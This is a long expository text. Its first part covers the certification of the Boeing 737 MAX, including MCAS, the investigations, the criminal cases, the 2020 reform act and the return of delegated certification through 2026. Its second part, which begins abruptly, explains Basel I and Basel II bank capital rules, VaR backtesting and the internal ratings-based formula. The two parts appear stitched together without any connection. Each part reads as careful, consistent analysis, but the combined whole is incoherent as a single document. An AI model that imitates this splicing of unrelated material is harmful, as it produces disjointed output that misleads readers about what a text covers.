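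**Boeing's unit members were under pressure.** The company's internal survey of November 2016 pointed to this, and the inspector general's office found similar complaints in its own survey the year before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw signs of pressure on unit members working on the 737 MAX and suggested that conflicting priorities might be the cause. The inspector general's 2020 history, however, stated that none of the problems his office had found related directly to work on that aircraft.

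Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had ignored warnings from specialist engineers during the certification of the 737 MAX and the 787. Pressure may well have discouraged people from asking about MCAS. But none of this evidence shows that a unit member knew MCAS was unsafe and approved it out of fear, so pressure is the least well supported of the four explanations for the approval of MCAS.

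### Where the three official reports differ

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the House staff and the inspector general agreed that the FAA did not understand MCAS when it approved the 737 MAX, but they disagreed about why.

The House staff blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they attributed to regulatory capture. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had too few specialists involved and too little awareness of MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, but it did not allege regulatory capture. It did not consider extensive delegation itself to be the fault, but it thought direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

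The Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 audit, which concentrated on the FAA's procedures, found that the agency's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. On conflicts of interest, the Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA to check that members of Boeing's unit could work without pressure, but the auditors went further and concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure their independence. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737 MAX failures* that the auditors wanted changes beyond those the FAA had already made.

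The groups disagreed partly because they set out to do different things. The House staff had about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed senior Boeing managers, so they could investigate motives. They also worked for the committee's Democratic majority. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had about five months, covered only the flight controls and worked for the FAA, whose employees were among its members. The inspector general's office was auditing a process.

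Regulatory capture explains the approval of MCAS less well than it explains some of the FAA's other decisions. When FAA managers accepted Boeing's position on the 737 MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection, they overruled specialists who had studied the problem and objected. With MCAS, key specialists did not know enough to object. The FAA might have been slower to ask questions if it was too close to Boeing, but a fully independent agency with the same documents could also have missed the danger.

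### Whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules

Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, responded to the inspector general's 2020 history by saying that the FAA had followed its certification process and relied on assumptions that now needed to be reexamined (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737 MAX8 Timeline*). The inspector general's 2021 audit supported their claim that the FAA had followed its process.

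The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which safety standards applied to the aircraft. It was less sure that the aircraft met all of them. The panel could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with a rule on the autopilot. It also could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a stall-protection system. If they did, MCAS would not have satisfied FAA guidance that a single failure should not activate such a system by mistake. The House staff concluded that the regulatory system itself was flawed, because an aircraft model that Boeing and the FAA called compliant had crashed twice.

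The Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101) contributed most clearly to MCAS's certification, because it limited the review to Boeing's changes and whatever they affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they fell outside the review. But a faulty sensor could now make MCAS move the stabilizer.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine anything that could affect a change, and that it assess each change in the context of the whole aircraft. The inspector general likewise recommended updating the rule. The rule made it easier for Boeing to omit an analysis of what a bad sensor would do to MCAS, but nothing prevented Boeing from doing one. MCAS was itself a change and did fall under review, and Boeing had chosen to follow an industry standard on integrating aircraft systems that contained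 guidance for such an analysis.

### The part played by pilots and mechanics

Maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash. The refurbished sensor was faulty, and Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly documenting its repair showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. The captain of the previous day's flight also failed to report that his crew had cut power to the stabilizer. If he had, the next crew might have known what to do. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical trouble before its flight. A whistleblower alleged that airline staff opened its maintenance records the day after the crash, but the House staff could not say whether anyone had altered them.

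Critics also questioned the pilots' experience. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200, but their manuals did not mention MCAS. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, though he had reportedly not trained on the airline's 737 MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207.

The pilots' mistakes help explain the crashes but do not excuse the safety assessment. The case against the Ethiopian pilots looks stronger because they flew after the FAA had published its emergency instructions. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that they did cut power to the stabilizer, could not trim by hand and later restored the power, after which MCAS activated again. Pilots with more practice might have retrimmed the aircraft electrically before cutting the power, or kept its speed down. But Boeing had relied on prompt and correct action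 by the crew as its main protection against a wrong activation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that Boeing's basic assumptions about trained crews did not appear to hold in either accident.

### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. The admission is the strongest evidence that Boeing withheld information, but it does not establish that Boeing deceived the engineers who certified the flight controls.

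Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. They accused him of hiding the expansion of MCAS from the FAA and so defrauding the airlines that bought the aircraft. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator, Forkner messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors argued that he then had a duty to correct what he had said. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the company had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud.

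The case against Boeing lasted longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that the company had broken the 2021 agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected the plea agreement in December. The department then agreed not to prosecute if Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion to a fine, compensation for victims' families and safety improvements. Some of the families objected, but the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. By then no court had convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the certification of the 737 MAX.

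## Boeing's certification powers withdrawn and returned, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, after the two crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. Between those years, Congress restricted how the FAA could delegate design approval. Boeing regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates in July 2026, but the limits on delegating design approval are still law.

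### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 the U.S. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the act deleted the 2018 instruction to "delegate fully", so the FAA no longer had to justify keeping work for its own engineers.

Congress also stopped companies from appointing unit members without FAA approval. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a company that designs aircraft, engines or propellers has had to apply to the FAA for each new member since January 2022, and the agency has 30 days to decide. Boeing still picks the candidates and pays them, but the FAA can now withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate, without waiting for the company to suspend the member. The member can appeal within the agency but not to a court.

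The act also limited what the FAA can delegate. According to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), the FAA may not delegate certification tasks on safety-critical design features to Boeing until it has reviewed and verified all assumptions about how pilots will behave, known as human-factors assumptions. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's four-second assumption before delegating MCAS, if FAA engineers had known enough about the software to recognize it as safety-critical.

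The act's disclosure duties are meant to give them that knowledge. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA which information in an application is critical to safety. In *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency describes policies it drafted in 2023 on how a manufacturer should report later changes that materially alter its earlier submissions. The drafts also set points during certification at which the FAA would reconsider whether a design is new or unusual. A duty to report material changes would have given Boeing a reason to go back to the FAA when it strengthened MCAS. But the manufacturer still judges which changes are material, and Boeing might have decided that this one was not.

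Finally, Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, with civil penalties that fall on the supervisor personally. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, notes that interference includes undue pressure and assigning members work unrelated to certification. A unit member must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates before informing the FAA, so Boeing is the first to investigate its own managers.

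### Complaints of pressure after the new law

In September 2022 the FAA issued a policy to implement the ban on interference. It required companies to monitor for interference, investigate every allegation and train their unit members on the policy. It also gave members a clear way to speak to FAA certification officials at any time, which Boeing's layers of managers had made difficult.

*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT OIG, 2024) found that Boeing had taken almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. After Boeing updated its procedures manual in June 2023, it did so within seven days, but its reports still left out details that the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing had investigated properly. The FAA had closed only 14 of the 34 allegations reviewed in the audit, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been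 open for more than 454 days on average.

The 2020 act also ordered an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at companies that build airliners. The FAA was supposed to convene it within 30 days but appointed its 24 members only in January 2023. They came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with delegated authority, and included independent engineers and a lawyer. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so none could pass without at least two from the eight members supplied by airlines and companies with delegated authority.

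The panel reported in February 2024 and made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. It found that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against unit members. According to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, it also found that people throughout the company did not thoroughly understand its safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding hazards and reducing risks before they cause an accident.

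Boeing had promised to create a safety management system in its 2015 settlement with the FAA, and the 2020 act required all airliner manufacturers to have one by December 2024. But the FAA's final rule gives existing manufacturers until May 2027. The agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking their completion.

Two of the 14 recommendations in the Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit were still open in June 2026, more than five years later, according to that office. One is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, which had left the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors outside the review. The other is to write better procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training needs, which had not fully understood MCAS. Both gaps contributed directly to the approval of MCAS, so these recommendations are among the more important ones.

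### The first attempt to return the certificates

An airworthiness certificate is the last approval an aircraft needs before delivery. Boeing and the FAA have divided the work as follows since 2019.

| From | 737 MAX certificates | 787 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2019 | FAA | Boeing |
| February 15, 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| September 29, 2025 | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks, for some aircraft | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks, for some aircraft |
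| July 20, 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

When the FAA took over issuing certificates for the 737 MAX, it said it would continue until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes", according to the airline blog View from the Wing (2026). It took over issuing them for the 787 because of manufacturing faults, including gaps between fuselage sections. The gaps were small (Boeing's limit was about the thickness of two sheets of printer paper), but the resulting repairs and delays cost more than $5.8 billion.

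In August 2023, after more than 900 final inspections, FAA managers asked their superiors to let Boeing issue the certificates again. The official who drafted the request told the inspector general's auditors that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had improved steadily. The auditors ran a regression on the official's own data for the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month. From December 2020 to July 2023, the increase came to nearly three problems per aircraft:

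0.091 × 31 months ≈ 2.8

The FAA had made only three inspections of the 787, too few to show a trend. The rise for the 737 may reflect closer inspection rather than worsening aircraft, but it did not support a claim of steady improvement.

DOT OIG also asked the FAA for its criteria for returning the work. The FAA said criteria existed but could not produce them. The managers who supported the return did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure at Boeing. Yet FAA managers had told the auditors that members of Boeing's unit were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, since Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft until it has the certificate. When the unit did these inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time and leave the inspector too little time before delivery. The FAA made Boeing schedule inspections in advance.

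The managers argued that nobody could tell whether Boeing's measures against pressure worked until its employees resumed final inspections. That is a reasonable argument for a limited trial, but a trial needs a standard that Boeing could fail to meet. The auditors recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning the work, and the agency agreed to do so by September 30, 2025.

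### The door plug

Senior FAA officials had not approved the managers' request by January 5, 2024, when a door plug blew out of the 737 MAX 9 operating Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a fuselage panel that fills an unused exit. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets. A photograph taken after the repair showed the plug closed, with no retention bolts in three visible locations.

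Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when the FAA was issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself. Delegated certification therefore cannot explain why the aircraft left the factory without the bolts. An FAA inspector at the end of the production line did not notice that they were missing, and a Boeing employee in the same position might not have either.

The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. It also capped 737 MAX production and placed more inspectors in Boeing's factories. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands off" before the accident and faulted its earlier audits, according to Reuters' *FAA vows to hold Boeing accountable* (2024).

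The inspector general's report supports Whitaker's criticism. FAA inspectors performed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, while agency policy required 54. But the inspectors largely chose what to examine, and they rarely came outside the first shift on weekdays. They also did not keep a full record of which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes on the 737 and 787 they had checked. At the 737 plant, they recorded 107 problems with inspection and testing and classified only 3 as systemic. Boeing did not have to find the root cause of problems that the FAA considered isolated.

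The auditors also found evidence that early checks matter. Boeing requires a "first article inspection", in which a supplier uses an early part to show that its process can meet the design. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a completed inspection on record, and it was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. With so few sections this could be coincidence, but it suggests that the FAA could have learned more from those records than from inspecting the finished aircraft again.

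### The alternating weeks as an experiment

In 2022 the FAA extended Boeing's broader ODA authorization for three years instead of the standard five, so that Boeing could show it had made improvements, including in the independence of its ODA unit. In her letter, Cantwell asked the FAA whether Boeing had met those conditions and what criteria it would have to satisfy to regain delegated work. When the authorization came up for renewal in May 2025, the FAA renewed it for another three years.

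The FAA (2025) then let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks starting September 29, the day before the agency's deadline for setting criteria. In its announcement, the FAA cited a thorough review of production quality but did not list the criteria Boeing had met.

The FAA (2026) announced on July 17 that Boeing could issue all the certificates again from July 20. It said that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. Those months were in effect an experiment in which two groups of inspectors examined aircraft from the same factories.

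Alternating weeks were a better test than the comparison of successive periods behind the 2023 request, because a faulty batch of parts or an influx of new workers would probably affect both groups of aircraft about equally. If Boeing's inspectors had been finding far fewer problems than the FAA's, an eight-month comparison could well have exposed it.

But the number of problems found depends on how many exist as well as how carefully people look:

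problems found = problems present × share detected

The trial could show that Boeing's inspectors were about as good as the FAA's, but not that either group was good enough. If each aircraft reached final inspection with ten faults and each group found four, their findings would be comparable, but each would have missed six. The door plug blowout is a reason to doubt that the FAA's inspections were an adequate standard.

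Even the claim that the two groups were equally good depends on their having seen similar aircraft. The trial covered only "some" aircraft, and the FAA did not explain how it or Boeing chose them. If Boeing could hold a troublesome aircraft back until an FAA week, its own inspectors would see fewer faults however diligent they were. Assigning aircraft at random would have removed this doubt.

Boeing's employees also knew that the agency was watching, and the company wanted the work back. They may have been more careful, and their managers more patient, than they will be when a delivery is late and the comparison has ended. Eight months is also a short time in which to detect rare mistakes. If Boeing's unit had certified 200 aircraft (an invented figure) without missing a dangerous defect, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

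The FAA's 2026 conclusion may well be right, but its July announcement contained no figures that would let outsiders check it. The announcement omitted the number of aircraft, the number and seriousness of the problems found, and how large a difference would have counted against Boeing. Outside checks matter because in 2023 an FAA official described an improvement, while auditors with access to the data found the reverse.

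View from the Wing argued that the trial suggests direct FAA certification would add no safety value. The result gives that view some support for the final certificate. The FAA could test it further by having its inspectors re-examine a random sample of Boeing-certified aircraft without knowing what Boeing had found. The agency has promised continued inspections and audits but did not mention such a check.

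The trial provides no evidence about delegated design approval. MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a perfect final inspection for conformity would have passed it. To find its flaw, someone had to question the safety assessment years earlier, and neither group of inspectors in the trial reviewed safety assessments.

### Whether inspectors are better used earlier

The FAA's main argument for returning certification powers to Boeing was that its own inspectors would be more useful doing other work. Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, said they would spend more time finding and addressing risks earlier in manufacturing. Examples the FAA had given in 2025 included watching critical assembly stages, examining trends and checking that mechanics follow the approved design.

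The door plug case supports this argument. An inspector who watched the rivet repair, or checked its paperwork the same day, would have been more likely to notice the missing bolts than one who saw the finished aircraft weeks later. The 787's fuselage records also support the argument.

The benefit depends on the FAA doing the earlier work well, however, and the inspector general had found serious weaknesses in it. When the FAA accepted the 2024 recommendations, it planned to finish guidance on assessing risk inside Boeing's factories by September 2025 and a structured approach to audits by March 2026. It gave itself until September 2027 to improve the systems that record audits and repeat violations, and to account for Boeing's many suppliers. The FAA gave up the final check more than a year before it expected to finish these improvements.

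### What closer scrutiny cost

Closer FAA involvement in design approval has made certification slower. Broderick reported in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation*, in the trade magazine Aviation Week, that approvals of new products were taking longer than ever, partly because of the scrutiny the 2020 act required. The FAA also has few people for the extra work. View from the Wing put the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, a tiny fraction of Boeing's engineering staff.

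Two further versions of the 737 MAX took a long time to certify. The FAA (2026) approved the small 737 MAX 7 on August 3 after what it called almost a decade of review. Its staff had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The larger MAX 10 followed on October 20, after nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Airlines had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s, more than 30 percent of outstanding 737 MAX orders, and had received none.

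The act cannot explain all of this delay, since the MAX 7's review began several years before Congress passed it. Some of the time went into making the aircraft safer. Before approving the MAX 7, the FAA required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The agency also required changes to the flight-control software and the cockpit alerts.

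The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which Boeing plans to introduce across the 737 MAX family. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes the aircraft as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. One completed case is not enough to separate the cost of the new rules from the cost of fixing this design.

The FAA also kept some control over how fast Boeing builds aircraft. In November 2026, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing had passed one regulatory step for a new 737 assembly line, the North Line. The company still had to complete an FAA audit before it could start deliveries and speed up production.

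## How Basel II turned banks' own risk estimates into capital requirements

Bank regulators began with fixed international capital rules in 1988. They later let banks use their own risk estimates to calculate their capital requirements, first for trading in 1996 and then for ordinary lending under Basel II in 2004.

### Why banks must hold capital

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. Some of its borrowers default every year, and the bank covers the average loss from interest and provisions, which are sums it sets aside for bad loans. In some years losses run far above average, and capital absorbs the excess. A bank with 100 million in loans, 92 million in debts and 8 million in capital can lose 5 million and still repay everyone it owes, but a loss of 10 million would leave it 2 million short.

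Banks have a reason to hold as little capital as they can. A bank that reduces its capital frees resources for profitable investments but becomes more likely to fail, as the Basel Committee noted in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international minimum standards that each country then puts into its own rules.

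### Fixed weights under Basel I

The Committee's twelve member countries agreed in its first accord, Basel I, that international banks should have capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992 (*International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, 1988). At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' money and published reserves. The rest could include long-term debt that ranks behind a bank's other debts, although the Committee acknowledged that such debt absorbs losses only in a liquidation. One member country wanted to count core capital alone.

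A bank calculated its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by one of five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed 8 million in capital for every 100 million it lent them. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, so the same amount of lending required 4 million. Loans to banks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, required 1.6 million, and loans to OECD governments usually required no capital.

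The Committee preferred this system to a plain ratio of capital to total assets, partly because a plain ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets. It conceded that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements".

Within each class, the weights rewarded risk. A loan to a struggling company needed the same capital as a loan to a sound one, but the struggling company paid more interest. Suppose that, after average losses, a bank earns 0.5 percent a year on loans to sound companies and 1 percent on loans to weak ones (invented figures). On 100 million of loans backed by 8 million of capital, its return on capital is:

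sound companies: 0.5 / 8 = 6.25%

weak companies: 1.0 / 8 = 12.5%

An unweighted capital ratio would have created the same temptation across all of a bank's assets. Basel I confined that temptation to assets within the same risk class, but some classes were very broad.

Banks could also exploit the boundaries between classes. A promise to lend for more than a year counted as half a loan, while a shorter promise counted as nothing. A bank could therefore promise a customer credit for 364 days, renew the promise every year and never hold capital against it.

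### Trading models and the 1996 backtest

Basel I dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers would fail to repay. Banks that trade bonds, shares and currencies can also lose money when prices move, and in April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard method for measuring this market risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead. In 1995 the Committee proposed allowing this, describing its proposal as a response to the industry's request. It amended the accord the following year.

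The models calculate value at risk (VaR), the loss a bank should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. To set capital, banks used the ten-day loss at 99 percent confidence. The requirement was roughly that figure multiplied by at least three, so a bank with a VaR of 100 million needed at least about 300 million in capital.

A bank could lower its requirement by building a model that understated its losses. To discourage this, the Basel Committee set out a test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank compared its trading result on each of the last 250 or so trading days with its model's one-day VaR for that day. A loss larger than the VaR was an "exception". An accurate model should average 250 × 1% = 2.5 exceptions, and the multiplier rose if there were too many.

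| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the bank could avoid the increase only by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was automatic in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, and a supervisor who found severe problems could bar the bank from using the model.

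The Committee published the test's error rates, and they were high. An accurate model has a 10.8 percent chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model whose VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 2 percent of days, instead of the intended 1 percent, still has a 43.9 percent chance of staying in the green zone. Even if losses exceed the VaR on 3 percent of days, the model has a 77.9 percent chance of staying out of the red zone. The Committee knew that no cut-off would catch most bad models without also penalizing many good ones. It considered a clear but imperfect test better than leaving everything to supervisors' judgement.

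The test counted how often losses exceeded the VaR, but not by how much. A supervisor could consider the size of a loss in the yellow zone, but a single enormous loss counted as one exception and left the bank in the green zone. VaR models also rely on past market behaviour, and the Committee warned that a change in markets would affect all of them. After a long calm period, a model that ignored the possibility of a crash could have an excellent record.

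### The Basel II formula for mortgages

Basel II extended the use of banks' own estimates from trading to ordinary lending. The Committee published its detailed proposal for comment in *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) and adopted the accord in June 2004. *Basel 2 at mid 2006* (2006), a paper for the G-24 group of developing countries, cites a 2004 survey in which 88 of 107 respondents from countries outside the Committee intended to adopt Basel II, though not necessarily the parts that use banks' own models.

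*The First Pillar*, the part of the Basel Committee's accord on minimum requirements, describes two ways of calculating capital for loans. Under the standard method, regulators still set the weights, but the weights for loans to companies now depended on credit ratings from outside agencies and ranged from 20 to 150 percent. The weight for home mortgages fell from 50 to 35 percent.

The alternative was the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which an approved bank put its own estimates into the Committee's formula. For loans to companies, the IRB had two versions. In the foundation version, the bank estimated the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimated the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. For mortgages, the IRB had one version, in which banks estimated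 both numbers for each pool of similar loans.

The formula for mortgages is:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD], with R = 0.15

- K is the capital requirement as a share of the amount lent.
- PD and LGD are the bank's estimates, written as decimals. The LGD has to reflect an economic downturn, when houses may sell for less.
- R is the asset correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' finances depend on the general economy. At 0 they would default independently of one another.
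- N(x) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, falls below x.
- G(p) reverses N. It gives the point on the curve that has probability p below it, so G(0.01) is −2.326 and G(0.999) is 3.090.
- 0.999 is the confidence level. The Committee wanted losses to exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average.

The formula builds on a 1974 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Oldrich Vasicek later extended the model to large collections of loans, where each borrower's finances depend partly on the economy and partly on its own luck. The formula assumes economic conditions so bad that they occur once in a thousand years, and gives the share of borrowers who would default under them.

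Take a pool of mortgages with a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 20 percent. In normal conditions, a borrower defaults if its position falls 2.326 standard deviations below average. The terrible economy moves every borrower closer to that point, by √0.15 × 3.090 = 1.197. Dividing by √0.85, or 0.922, adjusts for the fact that only individual luck now remains uncertain:

(−2.326 + 1.197) / 0.922 ≈ −1.225

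N(−1.225) ≈ 0.1103

About 11 percent of borrowers would default, instead of 1 percent. The formula then subtracts the PD, because the bank is supposed to cover average losses with provisions. If its provisions fall short, it has to deduct the difference from its capital. What remains is:

K = 0.20 × (0.1103 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0201

The bank multiplies K by 12.5 (1 divided by 8 percent) to get a risk weight of about 25 percent. With a PD of 0.5 percent, the same steps give about 16 percent. The requirements on 100 billion of mortgages compare as follows.

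| Method | Risk weight | Capital, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 50% | 4.0 |
| Basel II, standard method | 35% | 2.8 |
| Basel II, IRB with PD of 1% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Basel II, IRB with PD of 0.5% | 16% | 1.25 |

These figures leave out a scaling factor with which the Committee intended to keep total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged. The Committee provisionally estimated the factor at 1.06 in 2004, which would raise the two IRB requirements to about 2.1 and 1.3 billion.

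If the bank in this example halves its estimate of PD, its requirement falls by about 38 percent. Halving its estimate of LGD cuts the requirement by exactly half. The Committee wanted capital to follow risk, so a lower requirement is appropriate if the mortgages really are safer. But a bank that holds 1.25 billion of capital against 100 billion of mortgages has no capital left once losses exceed its provisions by 1.25 percent of the loans.

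### How hard the estimates were to check

A trading model produces about 250 results a year to compare with its predictions, while a mortgage model that predicts defaults over one year produces only one. The bank may have thousands of borrowers, but they all live through the same economy, so a good year for one tends to be a good year for most. Testing the formula's once-in-a-thousand-years standard directly would take many centuries.

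PD is easier to check than the thousand-year loss, but a few years of data can still mislead. By the formula's own assumptions, if the true long-run default rate is 1 percent, the rate in a typical (median) year is much lower:

N(−2.326 / 0.922) ≈ 0.0058, or 0.58%

A few very bad years bring the average up to 1 percent. A bank that had seen only ordinary years could therefore report a PD near 0.5 percent in good faith, and its supervisor would find that the bank's records matched. Basel II required estimates to represent long-run experience, but that requirement did not give banks the recession data they lacked.

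The Committee said it chose a confidence level as high as 99.9 percent partly because banks would make mistakes in their risk estimates. The margin for error was smaller than it looks. If a bank set its capital and provisions using a PD of 0.5 percent when the true figure was 1 percent, losses would exceed that capital and provisions about once in 140 years instead of once in a thousand, under the formula's assumptions.

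LGD was even harder to estimate. The Committee considered a formula for converting a bank's average LGD into a downturn LGD, like the one it used for PD, but decided that banks' methods were still changing too much for a single formula. Each bank instead estimated its own downturn losses under general supervisory standards. For mortgages, that meant judging how far house prices might fall.

Even the correlation of 0.15, which the Committee supplied, came partly from banks. The Committee took large international banks' own calculations of the capital they needed and worked backwards to the correlation that would produce roughly those figures. It also worked backwards from historical loss data collected by supervisors, which gave it some independent evidence. If the Committee had used 0.04, its correlation for credit cards, the requirement on the 100 billion of mortgages with a PD of 1 percent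 would have been about 0.6 billion instead of 2.0 billion.

The formula also treated each loan as part of a large, diversified portfolio, because the Committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan. This made the calculation practical for many banks and countries. But a bank that lent only in one region, where a single factory closure or local housing slump could hurt many borrowers at once, had the same capital requirement as a bank with similar loans spread across a country. The Committee left supervisors to deal with such concentrations.

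### Approval and the other safeguards

To get approval, a bank had to convince its supervisor that its models predicted defaults well and had no known material biases. It had to test them on data it had not used to build them, and show that the borrowers in the data resembled its current ones. It also had to add a margin of caution to its estimates, and a larger one where the data were poor. If the bank later fell short of the requirements, it had to produce a plan to fix the problem or show that the effect was immaterial. Otherwise the supervisor would reconsider its approval.

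Approval also depended on internal checks, done mostly by the bank's own employees, as at Boeing. The unit responsible for the rating system had to be independent of the staff who made loans, who benefited from low estimates of risk. But that unit helped both to develop and to validate the models, so it was partly checking its own work. Internal auditors, or an equally independent group, had to review the system at least once a year. Each country could decide whether to require outside auditors as well.

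Under the use test, a bank had to rely on its risk estimates in its own business, including when approving loans and managing risk. It also had to have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years. The test was sensible because a bank that understates risk in its own decisions will make bad loans and lose money. However, it was weaker against errors that the bank's managers shared. If they believed that house prices would not fall, they would use the same optimistic estimate for lending and for capital. Banks could also use different figures for different purposes if they documented the differences and satisfied the supervisor that they were reasonable.

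Banks also had to run stress tests to see how a worse economy would affect their capital requirements. Each bank chose its own test, subject to the supervisor's review. The Committee did not ask for a worst case, and gave two consecutive quarters of zero growth as an example of a suitable scenario. That is far milder than the extreme downturn built into the formula, but banks used the test for a different purpose, to see how their estimates of PD and LGD would change.

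Minimum requirements were the first of the accord's three "pillars". The Basel Committee's 2006 compilation of the accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, sets out the other two. Under the second, supervisors reviewed each bank's risks as a whole and could respond where the minimum was not enough. They were supposed to deal with concentrated lending as part of this review. Under the third, banks published information about their risks and capital so that investors could judge them. Investors could charge a careless bank more for funding, but they saw only summaries, not individual loans, so they were even less able than supervisors to tell whether a PD was right.

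### Why regulators accepted the models

The main argument for models was that fixed weights measured risk badly and rewarded banks for exploiting them. Regulators also hoped banks would manage risk better if their capital requirements depended on measuring it well. In 1996 the Committee said its standards for banks that used trading models reinforced supervisors' efforts to improve risk management across financial markets. In 2004 it said it did not intend to dictate the details of banks' risk management, because markets and products differed too much between countries.

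To encourage banks to adopt the more advanced methods, the Committee designed the rules so that measuring risk more carefully would lower a bank's capital requirement. But a bank could get the same reduction by underestimating its risk, and supervisors had few quick ways to tell careful measurement from optimism.

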